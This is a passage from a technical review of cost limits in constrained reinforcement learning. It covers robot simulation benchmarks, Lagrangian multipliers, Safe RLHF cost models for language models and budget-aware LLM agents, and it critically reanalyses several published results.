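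Averaging across tasks has the same effect. Ji and colleagues summarise each implementation by dividing its average normalised reward by its average normalised cost over ten tasks. Their version of constrained policy optimisation broke the limit on all four navigation tasks, by 10% to 75%, and scored 0.56. An older implementation of TRPO with a multiplier broke the limit on two tasks, by 2% and 34%, and scored 0.46. Very low costs in the running tasks made up for the breaches elsewhere. The ratio also rises when an agent reduces cost far below the limit, which the limit does not require.

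### Converting between units

Limits from different papers may use different units. For navigation tasks, Li, Kooij and Spaan set a limit of 10 per episode, which allows an agent as much time in a danger zone as the original limit of 25. Their episodes have 400 steps instead of 1,000, but each step covers 2.5 times as much simulated time, so both limits allow 2.5% of the same total time. The new limit is stricter for very brief contacts, which each add 1 to the total cost however long a step is. An agent can have only 10 of these per episode, compared with 25 under the original limit.

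A limit per episode and a limit per step are equivalent only if all episodes have the same length. In some running tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. A robot that sprints from the start and falls after 20 steps has a cost of 20, so it meets a limit of 25 per episode. Its cost per step is 1, which is 40 times the per-step limit of 0.025 that would be equivalent for a 1,000-step episode.

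Many algorithms work with discounted cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan convert an episode limit with the formula

discounted limit = d × (1 − γᵀ) / (T(1 − γ))

where T is the number of steps in an episode and γ is the discount factor. With d = 25, T = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the discounted limit is 2.5. Readers can easily misread published limits if they miss this step. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues compares the limit with discounted cost, so their limit of 103.12 for the ant corresponds to a steady speed of about 1.03. Someone who took it for a plain total over 1,000 steps would get a speed of 0.1.

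The formula assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode. If the discounted cost is counted from the start of the episode, early unsafe steps add much more to it than late ones. An agent that is unsafe for the first 25 steps and safe afterwards has a discounted cost of about 22, almost nine times the converted limit, although it meets the original limit exactly. An agent that is safe for the first 367 steps and unsafe for the remaining 633 has a discounted cost just under 2.5, so it meets the converted limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan average the discounted future cost over all the states an agent visits, and the second agent would far exceed the limit on that measure.

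## Simulation experiments that vary the cost limit

An experiment at a single cost limit gives one point on a task's return–cost frontier. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) measured whole frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In four, a simple robot called Point drives in circles, travels to goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. In the others, a simulated hopper, walker, cheetah or ant runs forward and incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a set speed.

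The March 2026 version of the study covers 2,480 training runs with PPO, each lasting 35 million steps. In 2,000 of these runs there was no limit at all. Spoor and colleagues instead fixed the multiplier at one of 25 values between 0.1 and 10, and trained ten agents with different random seeds at each value. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training and drew a smoothed curve through the 25 points for each task. In the other 480 runs they trained agents at two limits per task, with three ways of setting the multiplier:

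- a fixed value chosen from the sweep to match the limit
- the usual update, which raises the multiplier while cost is above the limit
- the PID update, with its derivative term switched off

### The effect of a tighter limit

With the usual update, the same change in the limit had very different effects:

| Task | Limits compared | Return at stricter limit | Return at looser limit | Change from tightening |
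|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 and 25 | 42.4 | 41.8 | +2% |
| Goal | 10 and 25 | 6.6 | 22.8 | −71% |
| Button | 10 and 25 | 0.5 | 5.6 | −92% |
| Push | 10 and 25 | 0.6 | 4.4 | −87% |
| Hopper | 25 and 400 | 1,683 | 1,683 | 0% |
| Walker | 25 and 400 | 3,128 | 3,400 | −8% |
| Cheetah | 25 and 400 | 2,746 | 2,940 | −7% |
| Ant | 25 and 400 | 3,387 | 2,727 | +24% |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 removed nearly all the return in Button but made no measurable difference in Circle, where the 0.6 difference in the table is far smaller than the variation between seeds. In the running tasks, a limit 16 times stricter reduced return by at most 8%, and the ant's return rose.

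The measured frontiers also have different shapes. Circle's is steep below a cost of about 20 and nearly flat above it, while Button's is close to a straight line. Spoor and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers test each task at one limit on a steep part of its frontier and one on a flatter part:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
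| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker, cheetah and ant | 5 and 400 |

Setting a limit for each task is a better basis for a benchmark than using 25 everywhere, but the limits are only for comparing algorithms. A limit of 400 lets a robot exceed its speed threshold on 40% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode. Spoor and colleagues compared the three update methods only at the limits for Push (10) and the running tasks (400).

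### Which method comes out best

Spoor and colleagues count a method as best if it has the highest return among those whose average cost is within the limit. By this rule, only the walker has the same winner at both limits:

| Task | Best at stricter limit | Best at looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Fixed multiplier | PID update |
| Goal | Usual update | None |
| Button | Usual update | PID update |
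| Push | Usual update | PID update |
| Hopper | Usual update | PID update |
| Walker | Usual update | Usual update |
| Cheetah | PID update | Fixed multiplier |
| Ant | PID update | Usual update |

They conclude that researchers can't judge an algorithm from a single limit. That conclusion is sound, but some of the switches in the table between which method does better are weak evidence for it. For the hopper at a limit of 400, the PID update had the higher return, 1,713 against 1,683, but the standard deviation between seeds was about 150 for both methods.

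Other results depend on very small differences in cost. In Goal at a limit of 25, the fixed multiplier and the usual update narrowly failed, with average costs of 25.48 and 25.52, and the PID update failed at 30.8. With a tolerance of one unit, the fixed multiplier would have won with a return of 23.8. In Push at a limit of 10, the PID update failed with a cost of 10.68, although its return was more than three times the winner's (1.98 against 0.59). The standard error of the PID update's cost over ten seeds is about 0.7, as large as the excess over the limit.

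The PID update's poor results at strict limits may also have a simpler cause. In Goal, its average cost was 27.5 at a limit of 10 and 30.8 at a limit of 25, so it hardly responded to the limit. If it changed the multiplier once per batch of 20,000 steps, it made 1,750 updates per run. With an integral gain of 0.0001, a constant excess of 17 over the limit would then have raised the multiplier by only about 3 over the run, from 1 to about 4. The sweep suggested that Goal needed a multiplier of 4.67. The runs may have ended before the multiplier reached that value, in which case a larger gain would change the ranking. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one set of PID gains.

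### A measure of steepness without units

Spoor and colleagues use the slope of a frontier to measure how restrictive a limit is. They conclude that limits are more restrictive in the running tasks because the slopes are steeper there, although they attribute the steeper slopes to the larger scale of the numbers. If scale explains the difference, the slopes can't support that conclusion.

The paper's results with the usual update show the problem. In Goal, tightening the limit reduced return by 16.2 and cost by 16.5, a slope of about 1. For the walker, it reduced return by 272 and cost by 359, a slope of about 0.8. Although the slopes are similar, Goal's return fell by 71% and its cost by 64%, while the walker's return fell by 8% and its cost by 94%. Multiplying the walker's reward by 100 would raise its slope to about 76 without changing its behaviour.

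Percentages remove the units but still depend on where the reward scale starts. If a task pays a constant bonus for staying upright, for example, every percentage loss looks smaller. A better measure expresses each change as a share of the full range of the frontier:

normalised slope = (change in return / range of return) ÷ (change in cost / range of cost)

Both ranges run from the policy with the lowest cost to the best policy without a limit. A straight frontier has a normalised slope of 1 everywhere. For the three-route delivery robot, return ranges from 4 to 12 and cost from 1 to 7. Raising the limit from 1 to 3 adds 75% of the return range and a third of the cost range, so the normalised slope is 2.25. From 3 to 7, the slope is 0.375. Neither slope changes if the designer rescales reward or cost or adds a constant to either.

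This measure identifies the strict part of a frontier, but it does not show how much of the return safety removes overall. Two tasks can have the same normalised slopes even if safety removes 5% of the return in one and 95% in the other, so researchers should publish the endpoints too.

### The hopper's frontier

The hopper's measured frontier of return against cost rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, much more slowly between 25 and 300, and steeply again above 300. If a designer can mix policies, the frontier of best achievable returns is concave, so it cannot become steeper again as cost increases.

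The study's averages show how mixing would help. With the usual update at a limit of 25, the hoppers earned 1,683 at a cost of 24.5. With the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 400, they earned 1,980 at a cost of 429. A designer who picked the second kind of hopper for 82% of episodes and the first kind for the rest would get a return of about 1,927 at a cost of 358. Hoppers trained with the usual update at a limit of 400 had that same cost but earned only 1,683. (The fixed-multiplier returns had a standard deviation of 623, so the size of the gap is uncertain.)

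Spoor and colleagues describe the odd shape but do not test what causes it. They suggest that smoothing across very variable seeds explains a related oddity, which is that the hopper's return falls as its cost rises over a small range of multipliers. What follows is inference from their methods.

Smoothing could distort the curve by blending neighbouring points that come from quite different gaits. In Circle, the fixed multiplier chosen for a limit of 25 produced an average cost of only 4.75, which Spoor and colleagues also attribute to smoothing.

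Variation between seeds could create a dip even without smoothing. If most hoppers at one multiplier learn to hop well but several at the next keep falling, the second average will lie well below the frontier. A fall also ends the episode early, so a hopper that moves fast but falls may have a middling cost and a poor return.

If the dip is real, imperfect training must also contribute. With a constant weight on cost, a fully optimised agent would never end up inside a dip, because the policy at one end or the other would score higher. In the sweep, however, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the reward and cost gradients to the same length before applying the multiplier. The effective weight on cost was therefore the multiplier times the ratio of the original lengths, which changes during training. Exact gradients, once rescaled, could cancel only at a multiplier of 1, so the intermediate policies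 in the sweep probably result partly from noise and unfinished training.

A plot of all 250 hopper runs as separate points would help distinguish these explanations. If some individual runs lie on or above the straight line between the two steep parts, averaging caused much of the dip.

### The same tasks with a different algorithm

The steep losses in Goal and Push depend heavily on how the agent learns. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained ordinary agents with a limit on average cost, separately for limits of 0, 5, 15 and 25. They used a modified version of SAC, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and trained for 3 million steps.

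| Task | PPO, limit 10 | PPO, limit 25 | Modified SAC, limit 5 | Modified SAC, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.4 | 41.8 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 6.6 | 22.8 | 26.8 | 28.5 |
| Button | 0.5 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 21.4 |
| Push | 0.6 | 4.4 | 18.5 | 20.2 |

The PPO results come from Spoor and colleagues, who used the usual update. The modified SAC agents sometimes exceeded their limits. In Circle, for example, their average cost was about 55 at a limit of 25. But at a limit of 5, their average costs were between 4 and 8, lower than those of the PPO agents at a limit of 10.

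In Goal, the modified SAC agents earned a return of 26.8 at a cost of 4.2, while the PPO agents earned 6.6 at a cost of 9.1. The best achievable return at a limit of 10 is therefore far above what the PPO agents achieved, and most of the 71% loss came from the training method. In Button, however, return fell sharply with both algorithms. This makes it more likely that a strict limit itself restricts the task, although both algorithms could be failing in the same way.

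Spoor and colleagues tested a more standard version of SAC in Circle, with 15 multipliers and five seeds, and found a worse frontier than PPO's, so SAC itself doesn't explain the advantage. Moghimi and Ávila Pires had added several other techniques to theirs, including networks that predict the whole range of possible returns and costs instead of only their averages.

A routine training setting can affect returns more than the cost limit does. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a faster set of simulated safety tasks that run on graphics processors. In its version of Push, lowering PPO's clip setting, which controls how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the returns of three safe-learning methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. The returns measured at each cost limit are therefore best read as a lower bound on what a task allows.

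### Sweeps in other simulated tasks

Tomilin and colleagues made the cost limit adjustable in all eight of their tasks and trained PPO with a multiplier at limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents' costs rose and fell with the limit. Tightening it from 25 to 15 reduced return by much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it, as expected if the frontier is concave. Training ran for 500 million steps, so unfinished training is a less likely explanation than in most studies.

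Two of the tasks are poor tests of the limit, though. In one, a humanoid has to keep low, and in the other, a walker has to avoid hazards along a path. On the easiest level of both, even PPO without a limit had an average cost below 25, so a limit of 25 would not have restricted it. Any gain from raising the limit to 35 would therefore come from how the agent trains, unless there is a better policy with an average cost above 25.

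Moghimi and Ávila Pires varied several limits at once. In CarGoal2, a car drives to a target among danger zones and vases. They gave one agent separate limits on time in danger zones, contact with vases and movement of vases:

| Limits relaxed from 0 to 25 | Return |
|---|---|
| None | −0.3 |
| Danger zones | 2.4 |
| Vase contact | 2.2 |
| Vase movement | 6.6 |
| Danger zones and vase movement | 13.3 |

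Relaxing only the limit on danger zones raised return by 2.7, and relaxing only the limit on vase movement raised it by 6.9. Relaxing both raised it by 13.6, more than the 9.6 total of the separate gains. This is probably because a car with only one limit relaxed still has to go around either the vases or the danger zones. Designers who test one limit at a time could therefore underestimate how much a set of limits reduces return.

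In *OmniPiano*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the cost limit for simulated robot hands that play a piece from a score. In one group of tasks, the cost measures how far the hands' total motor power exceeds a threshold. Xu and colleagues set the default limit at 0.02 per step, which gives 14.4 for a piece of 720 steps. They then trained a four-handed player at limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, using CPO and CUP, another safe-learning method.

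With CPO, the two looser limits gave higher reward and more accurate playing than the two stricter ones. With CUP, loosening the limit did not consistently help, and the loosest limit produced the least accurate playing of all. Both methods finished with average costs above the strictest limit.

Each of these results comes from only three seeds and 5 million steps. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method 20 times in their own tasks to measure how much the number of seeds matters. With three seeds, the 95% confidence interval typically extended about 40% on either side of the mean, compared with 22% for five seeds. In two tasks, the first three runs agreed closely enough to give a narrower interval than all 20 runs did. CUP's poor result at the loosest limit could therefore be chance. Missing the strictest limit may also be due to short training, as Xu and colleagues partly acknowledge.

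Xu and colleagues also found that the type of cost mattered. CPO reduced a cost that measured joints outside a permitted range without losing reward or accuracy compared with unconstrained PPO, but reducing a cost that measured excess power lowered both. In another test, they added hands while keeping the total power allowance and the limit the same. Players with four hands received less reward than those with two, and their costs fluctuated more. Sharing one allowance among more hands makes the same limit stricter, but four hands are also harder to coordinate, so the test can't separate the two effects.

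*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task from recent experience without retraining. The researchers varied the cost limit at test time in five environments. Their agents kept to most limits, and most violations occurred at limits close to zero. An older method they tested had an average cost of about 6 when the limit was 1.

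*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes a smaller sweep in a simulated racing task, at cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. The agents exceeded all three. At limits of 15 and 25 they had the same return and nearly the same cost (42.5 and 43.8), as if the limit made no difference. But the comparison is weak, because there was only one run at 15 and one at 35, with different settings from the runs at 25.

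### When a looser limit lowers return

Relaxing a limit cannot lower the best achievable return, but it can lower what a trained agent earns. The clearest cases come from the running tasks:

| Task and method | Return at stricter limit | Return at looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO with usual update (Spoor and colleagues) | 3,387 ± 23 at 25 | 2,727 ± 1,055 at 400 |
| Ant, modified SAC (Moghimi and Ávila Pires) | 3,336 ± 32 at 0 | 2,903 ± 1,054 at 25 |
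| Walker, Sauté (Moghimi and Ávila Pires) | 3,023 ± 89 at 5 | 2,065 ± 1,382 at 25 |

The ranges are standard deviations over ten runs in the top row and 95% confidence intervals over five runs in the others. The intervals overlap in both lower rows, and these are the most striking cases among several dozen comparisons, so chance may account for part of the pattern. The difference in the top row is about twice its standard error.

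The spread between runs grew much larger in all three cases. This suggests that a looser limit let some runs go badly wrong, rather than making every agent slightly worse. The theory of learning under limits associates strict limits with unreliable training, but in these running tasks training was less reliable under looser limits.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires observed that many of their agents used up their allowed cost early in the episode by running too fast, then switched to a safe speed. They suggest that the fast start and the change of pace make the robot unstable. A strict limit would prevent this by keeping the robot at speeds it can control. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the larger spread, since a robot that sometimes loses its balance will have very uneven returns.

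A drop of this kind also gives a minimum estimate of how far training fell short. The ants that Spoor and colleagues trained at a limit of 25 had an average cost of 27.8, well within a limit of 400, so the ants trained at 400 were at least 660 below the best achievable return. A designer who has trained agents at several limits can avoid this loss by using the agent with the highest return that meets the required limit, whichever limit it was trained for.

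When the cost limit is already strict, tightening it further can raise cost. In Goal, the modified SAC agents trained at a limit of 0 had an average cost of 8.2 and a return of −0.6. Those trained at a limit of 5 were safer and much better at the task, with a cost of 4.2 and a return of 26.8.

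## Limits in the training of language models and their agents

In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether a robot is in a danger zone. No comparable rule identifies harmful chatbot replies, so developers use human judgements to define the hazard and train a second model to predict those judgements.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which reply they prefer. Developers then train the language model to write replies that score well on the reward model. The prompt is treated as a state and the whole reply as one action, so each decision problem has a single step. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) warns that models trained this way may put helpfulness ahead of safety.

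*Safe RLHF* (2023) introduced a method with two scoring models. People judge helpfulness and harm separately. A reward model learns from the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learns from the harm judgements. The language model is then trained by the usual Lagrangian method, with a limit on the cost model's average score for its replies.

### What a cost of zero means

The cost model learns from comparisons through a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

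probability that people judge reply A more harmful than reply B = σ(c(A) − c(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If A's cost is 2 higher than B's, for example, the predicted probability is 88%. The probabilities depend only on differences between costs, so adding 5 to every cost would not change them. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine which replies have a cost above zero.

Safe RLHF therefore also trains the cost model on labels that mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng interpret such a label as a comparison with an imaginary borderline reply whose cost is zero, so the predicted probability that a reply with cost c is safe is σ(−c). This probability is 50% at a cost of zero, 88% at −2 and 12% at 2.

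Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* that Safe RLHF sets the limit at zero, so the average reply must be no worse than borderline. In practice, whoever writes the labelling instructions makes much of the choice about how strict this limit is. If they define "unsafe" more broadly, replies receive higher harm scores and the same limit of zero becomes stricter.

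The cost model can also put zero in the wrong place. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) observe that five replies to a prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels. They construct an example in which the comparisons push a safe reply above zero because other safe replies are safer. They also find that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to alarming words. It gave a cost of 0.80 to a reply that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It gave 0.70 to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical", so training against this cost model would penalise the refusal.

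Errors like these make the limit stricter than its designers intended. Li, Ruan and Geng describe an error that makes it looser, in control tasks where one accident tends to cause more, so that a few episodes have very high costs. The cost model learns from comparisons that show which episodes are worse but not by how much. It therefore underestimates the average cost, and a policy can appear to meet a limit that it breaks. To correct this, they train the cost model to score unsafe episodes above a positive margin instead of just above zero.

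In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a more general response, which is to train against the worst of a range of plausible objectives. They tested one of their algorithms on safety training for a language model, and it converged as their theory predicts, but convergence does not show that the model's replies became safer.

### How safe replies offset harmful ones

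Suppose 900 of 1,000 replies have a cost of −1 and the other 100 have a cost of 9. The average is zero, so the model meets the limit even though a tenth of its replies are almost certainly harmful.

The scale makes this kind of offsetting easier. Lowering a reply's cost from −2 to −6 modestly raises its predicted chance of being safe, from 88% to 99.8%. But that reduction allows another reply's cost to rise from 0 to 4, which cuts that reply's predicted chance of being safe from 50% to 2%. A firmer refusal to one user can therefore offset a dangerous answer to another.

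Chittepu and colleagues tackle a related problem, which is that a model can meet the limit on its training data by luck. Their method has three steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train under a pessimistic limit, which applies to the estimated average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on average cost from the test set. Return the model if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

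With 1,000 test replies and a standard deviation of 5, the 95% bound is about 0.26 above the measured average, so a model passes at a limit of zero only if its average is about −0.26 or lower. Chittepu and colleagues prove that their method returns an unsafe model no more often than a rate the user chooses. They trained three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that the method produced safe models with high probability and could improve helpfulness and harmlessness over earlier methods.

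"Unsafe" here still refers to the average, so safe replies can offset harmful ones. If the 900 safe replies above had a cost of −1.25 instead of −1, the average would be −0.225 and the model would pass the test despite its 100 harmful replies. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels, so the training does not determine the zero point of the cost scale. A developer who used the method would have to choose the limit by checking how the cost model scores replies that people have already labelled.

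Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit. Training maximises:

average reward − λ max(0, average cost − d)

This avoids the main weakness of an ordinary fixed penalty. The two-route delivery robot with a limit of 5 gains 0.4 parcels for each extra brush. If each brush above 5 has a penalty of 0.5, the robot gains 0.4 per brush up to the limit and loses 0.1 per brush beyond it, so its best plan is the even mixture of routes. Any penalty above 0.4 gives the same result, and the designer no longer has to find an exact value. Pandit and colleagues prove that a penalty of R/ε keeps the excess cost to at most ε, where R is a bound on the size of the reward. (If rewards can be as low as −R, breaking the limit can gain up to 2R, and the penalty has to be twice as large.)

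Human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The comparisons included jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. But Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained directly on safety labels, which agreed with human judgements about 92% of the time. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much the new penalty contributed.

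The classifier's costs run from 0 to 1, which limits how far refusals can offset high-cost replies. If the limit on the average cost is 0.1, at most a tenth of replies can have a cost of 1, however emphatic the refusals are. Because the limit still applies only to the average, individual replies can exceed it. Pandit and colleagues argue that enforcing it on each reply would require finding the worst violation among all possible replies, and that this would make training brittle.

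As a middle course, a designer can limit the average of max(0, c), where c is the cost of a reply. Replies with costs of −1 and −6 then both count as zero, so they cannot offset harmful replies. The model with 100 harmful replies would average 0.9 on this measure, instead of 0. A limit above zero would still allow some harmful replies, but extra caution elsewhere would not let the model produce more of them.

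### The effect of staying close to a reference model

RLHF normally includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the language fluent and makes it harder for the model to exploit errors in the reward model. It equals a strength β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' reply probabilities differ. For a fixed multiplier λ, training on one prompt maximises:

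Σ π(y) (r(y) − λc(y)) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of reply y, and π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model. To find the maximum, differentiate with respect to each π(y), with a constant ν to make the probabilities add up to 1:

r(y) − λc(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β − ν = 0

Solving for π(y) gives:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / β)

The best policy is the reference model with each reply reweighted according to its reward minus λ times its cost. Changing the limit on cost changes λ, which gradually changes the weight of every reply.

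Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give a full answer, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or a refusal, with a reward and cost of 0. The probability of a full answer is σ((1 − λ)/β). With no limit and β = 1, it is 73%, so limits above 0.73 do not bind. For a limit d below that, the probability of a full answer equals d, and the multiplier is:

λ = 1 − β log(d / (1 − d))

| Limit d | λ with β = 1 | λ with β = 0.1 | Best reward minus KL penalty, β = 1 |
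|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2.10 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | 3.20 | 1.22 | −0.27 |
| 0.01 | 5.60 | 1.46 | −0.63 |

The two-route delivery robot switched routes abruptly at one penalty. Here, every multiplier gives a different mixture of answers and refusals, so a designer who knows the right multiplier can use it as a fixed penalty and meet the limit. The smaller β is, the more precise the multiplier must be. At a limit of 0.25, setting the multiplier 0.1 too low raises the share of full answers from 25% to 27% if β is 1, but to 48% if β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the change between answering and refusing becomes abrupt, like the robot's switch between routes.

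The multiplier is a shadow price here too, but it measures how much reward minus the KL penalty changes per unit of cost. Reward alone changes by exactly 1 per unit of cost at every limit in the table. At d = 0.01 the multiplier is 5.60, and the other 4.60 comes from forcing the model far from its reference. A developer who took 5.60 as the loss of helpfulness per unit of cost would greatly overestimate that loss.

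No finite λ removes full answers, because an exponential weight is never zero. Once full answers are rare, each tenfold reduction in their probability requires λ to rise by about 2.3β. As the limit tightens from 0.01 to 0, λ grows without bound, but the objective falls only from −0.63 to −0.69.

An average limit concentrates the harmful replies it allows on the prompts where the reward model rates them as most helpful, because the formula applies the same multiplier to every prompt. If λ is 2.10 and β is 1, a prompt whose full answer has a reward of 5 and a cost of 1 gets that answer 95% of the time, while the prompt in the example gets its full answer 25% of the time.

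### Calculating the multiplier before training

Inserting the reweighted policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone, called the dual. For several prompts it is:

g(λ) = β × average over prompts of log(average over reference replies of exp((r − λc)/β)) + λd

The best multiplier λ minimises g. The slope of g is the limit d minus the average cost of the reweighted policy, so the minimum lies where that cost equals d, or at λ = 0 if the cost is already within the limit there. The slope never falls as λ rises, so a binary search can find the best λ.

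*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) first computes the best multiplier λ from the dual, then trains the language model on r − λc as an unconstrained problem. This removes the multiplier's swings during training, but it depends on the reward and cost models being accurate.

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) keep the language model frozen in the second stage. They sample replies from it, score them, and use the scores to search for the multiplier λ. When a user later sends a prompt, the model generates several replies and software picks the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called Best-of-N. A developer who wants a different limit can repeat the search with the same scored samples.

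Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the true one as the number of samples grows, but their guarantee is too loose to help choose a sample size. When β is 1, rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and the search covers multipliers up to 2, reducing just one of the guarantee's error terms to 0.1 would take hundreds of billions of replies per prompt. The case for using small samples therefore depends on the experiments.

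They varied the multiplier for two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Multipliers below the calculated value broke the limit, while those above it met the limit but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The calculated value for Llama was 0.6. Separate reward and cost models scored replies to 1,024 prompts in a further comparison. With no penalty, Best-of-N produced highly harmful replies. Raising the multiplier from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness with little further gain in harmlessness. A model fine-tuned with Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

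The calculated multiplier is not quite exact for Best-of-N, although Chittepu and colleagues treat it as exact. In the two-reply example with four samples, Best-of-N gives a full answer 94% of the time for any multiplier below 1 and 6% of the time for any multiplier above 1. No multiplier produces the 25% that the reweighted policy would. The jump occurs at different multipliers for prompts with different rewards and costs, which is probably why the averages measured across many prompts change smoothly.

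A second evaluation casts some doubt on the size of the effect. When GPT-4o-mini rated the same replies for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale of 1 to 10, its ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models. A judge that mostly rates overall quality would miss a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. But a higher multiplier may instead mainly select replies that cost models score as safer, without making them much safer. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations. Counting refusals would also help, since a lower helpfulness score could mean either more refusals or vaguer answers.

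### Whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Whether a limit binds depends on how reward and cost are related. With no limit, the optimal policy is the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). As the weight 1/β on reward grows, the average cost changes at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and cost under the current policy. Training for reward alone therefore makes replies less harmful if higher-reward replies tend to be safer, and more harmful if they tend to be less safe.

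*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced a large dataset of separate human judgements on helpfulness and harm, found no significant correlation between a reply's reward and whether people had labelled it safe. The correlation of 0.13 in the later experiments is also weak, and neither result suggests a strong conflict on average.

BeaverTails also trained the Alpaca-7B model with a multiplier on cost. Its costs fell and its rewards rose, according to fixed reward and cost models. Alpaca must have started well inside the return–cost frontier, where training can improve both at once. The result therefore cannot show how much helpfulness a stricter limit would remove from a model near the frontier.

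A weak overall correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness can also hide opposite relationships for different kinds of prompt. A clear and accurate answer to an ordinary question is usually both helpful and harmless, but when a prompt requests instructions to hurt someone, the details that make an answer useful also make it dangerous. A test that mixes the two kinds of prompt can make the trade-off look mild, and its result depends on the share of dangerous prompts. A test of how strict the limit should be would report the two kinds separately.

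### Limits on steps, calls and tokens

Language models increasingly work as agents that take many actions, and developers limit the resources they use. The question-answering agents in *CLAUSE* have separate multipliers for graph edges, steps and tokens. One agent scores each possible edge for usefulness and adds it only if the score exceeds the current penalty for adding an edge. It would add an edge with a score of 0.3 if the penalty were 0.2, but not if it were 0.4.

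After training, an operator can either set penalties for using resources or set caps that stop the agents when a resource runs out. On one question set, agents with adjustable multipliers answered 87.3% of questions correctly. Agents with fixed multipliers answered 84.6% correctly, took 6% longer and used 15% more edges.

However, the multipliers were probably not yet true shadow prices. In a test with a latency limit of 0.7 in scaled units, the agents' average latency cost was 0.738, and they met their limits only 34% of the time, compared with 12% without multipliers. Because latency was still above its limit, the latency multiplier had further to rise and did not yet measure how much accuracy an extra step would add.

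Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, trained agents to follow a budget that appears in the prompt. The agents used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most experiments took place in AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday digital tasks by writing code that calls simulated apps. After every turn, the agent saw its total and remaining budget in words. Each agent learned to manage one resource (steps, app calls or tokens) and trained on six budgets chosen at random, which makes it a limit-conditioned policy.

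Lamb and colleagues first trained an agent for task success alone and measured its usage in each episode. They then set the budgets at the 1st, 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of that usage, which for steps with the larger model were 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29. The budgets therefore range from one that nearly every episode would have exceeded to one that most would have met.

Untrained models did not reliably follow a stated budget. Even with a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model finished only 37% of tasks within budget, and the smaller model finished 19%. The better training rules raised both success within budget and how often agents kept to their budgets unaided. The trained agents' success rose with the budget and then levelled off, as a return–cost frontier does once the limit stops binding.

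The better-trained agents also made more app calls per step when they had fewer steps, averaging about 1.9 with 10 steps and 1.5 to 1.6 with 32. An agent trained only for success made about one call per step whatever its budget. Agents with step or token budgets generally used more steps or tokens when their budgets were larger. Agents with call budgets made calls according to the difficulty of the task and responded little to the size of the budget.

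Lamb and colleagues compared ten training rules that depend on the budget. The last column below shows how far each fell short of the best rule at each budget, averaged over eight experiments:

| Rule | Treatment of an episode that goes over budget | Average shortfall in success within budget |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned penalty, plus one that grows with the excess | 2.9 points |
| Gate | Score of 0 | 3.3 points |
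| Gate-Neg | Score of −1 | 6.0 points |
| Rate | Learned penalty only | 7.5 points |
| Trunc | Episode stops at the budget | 7.6 points |
| Linear-Mag | Penalty that grows with the excess only | 14.0 points |

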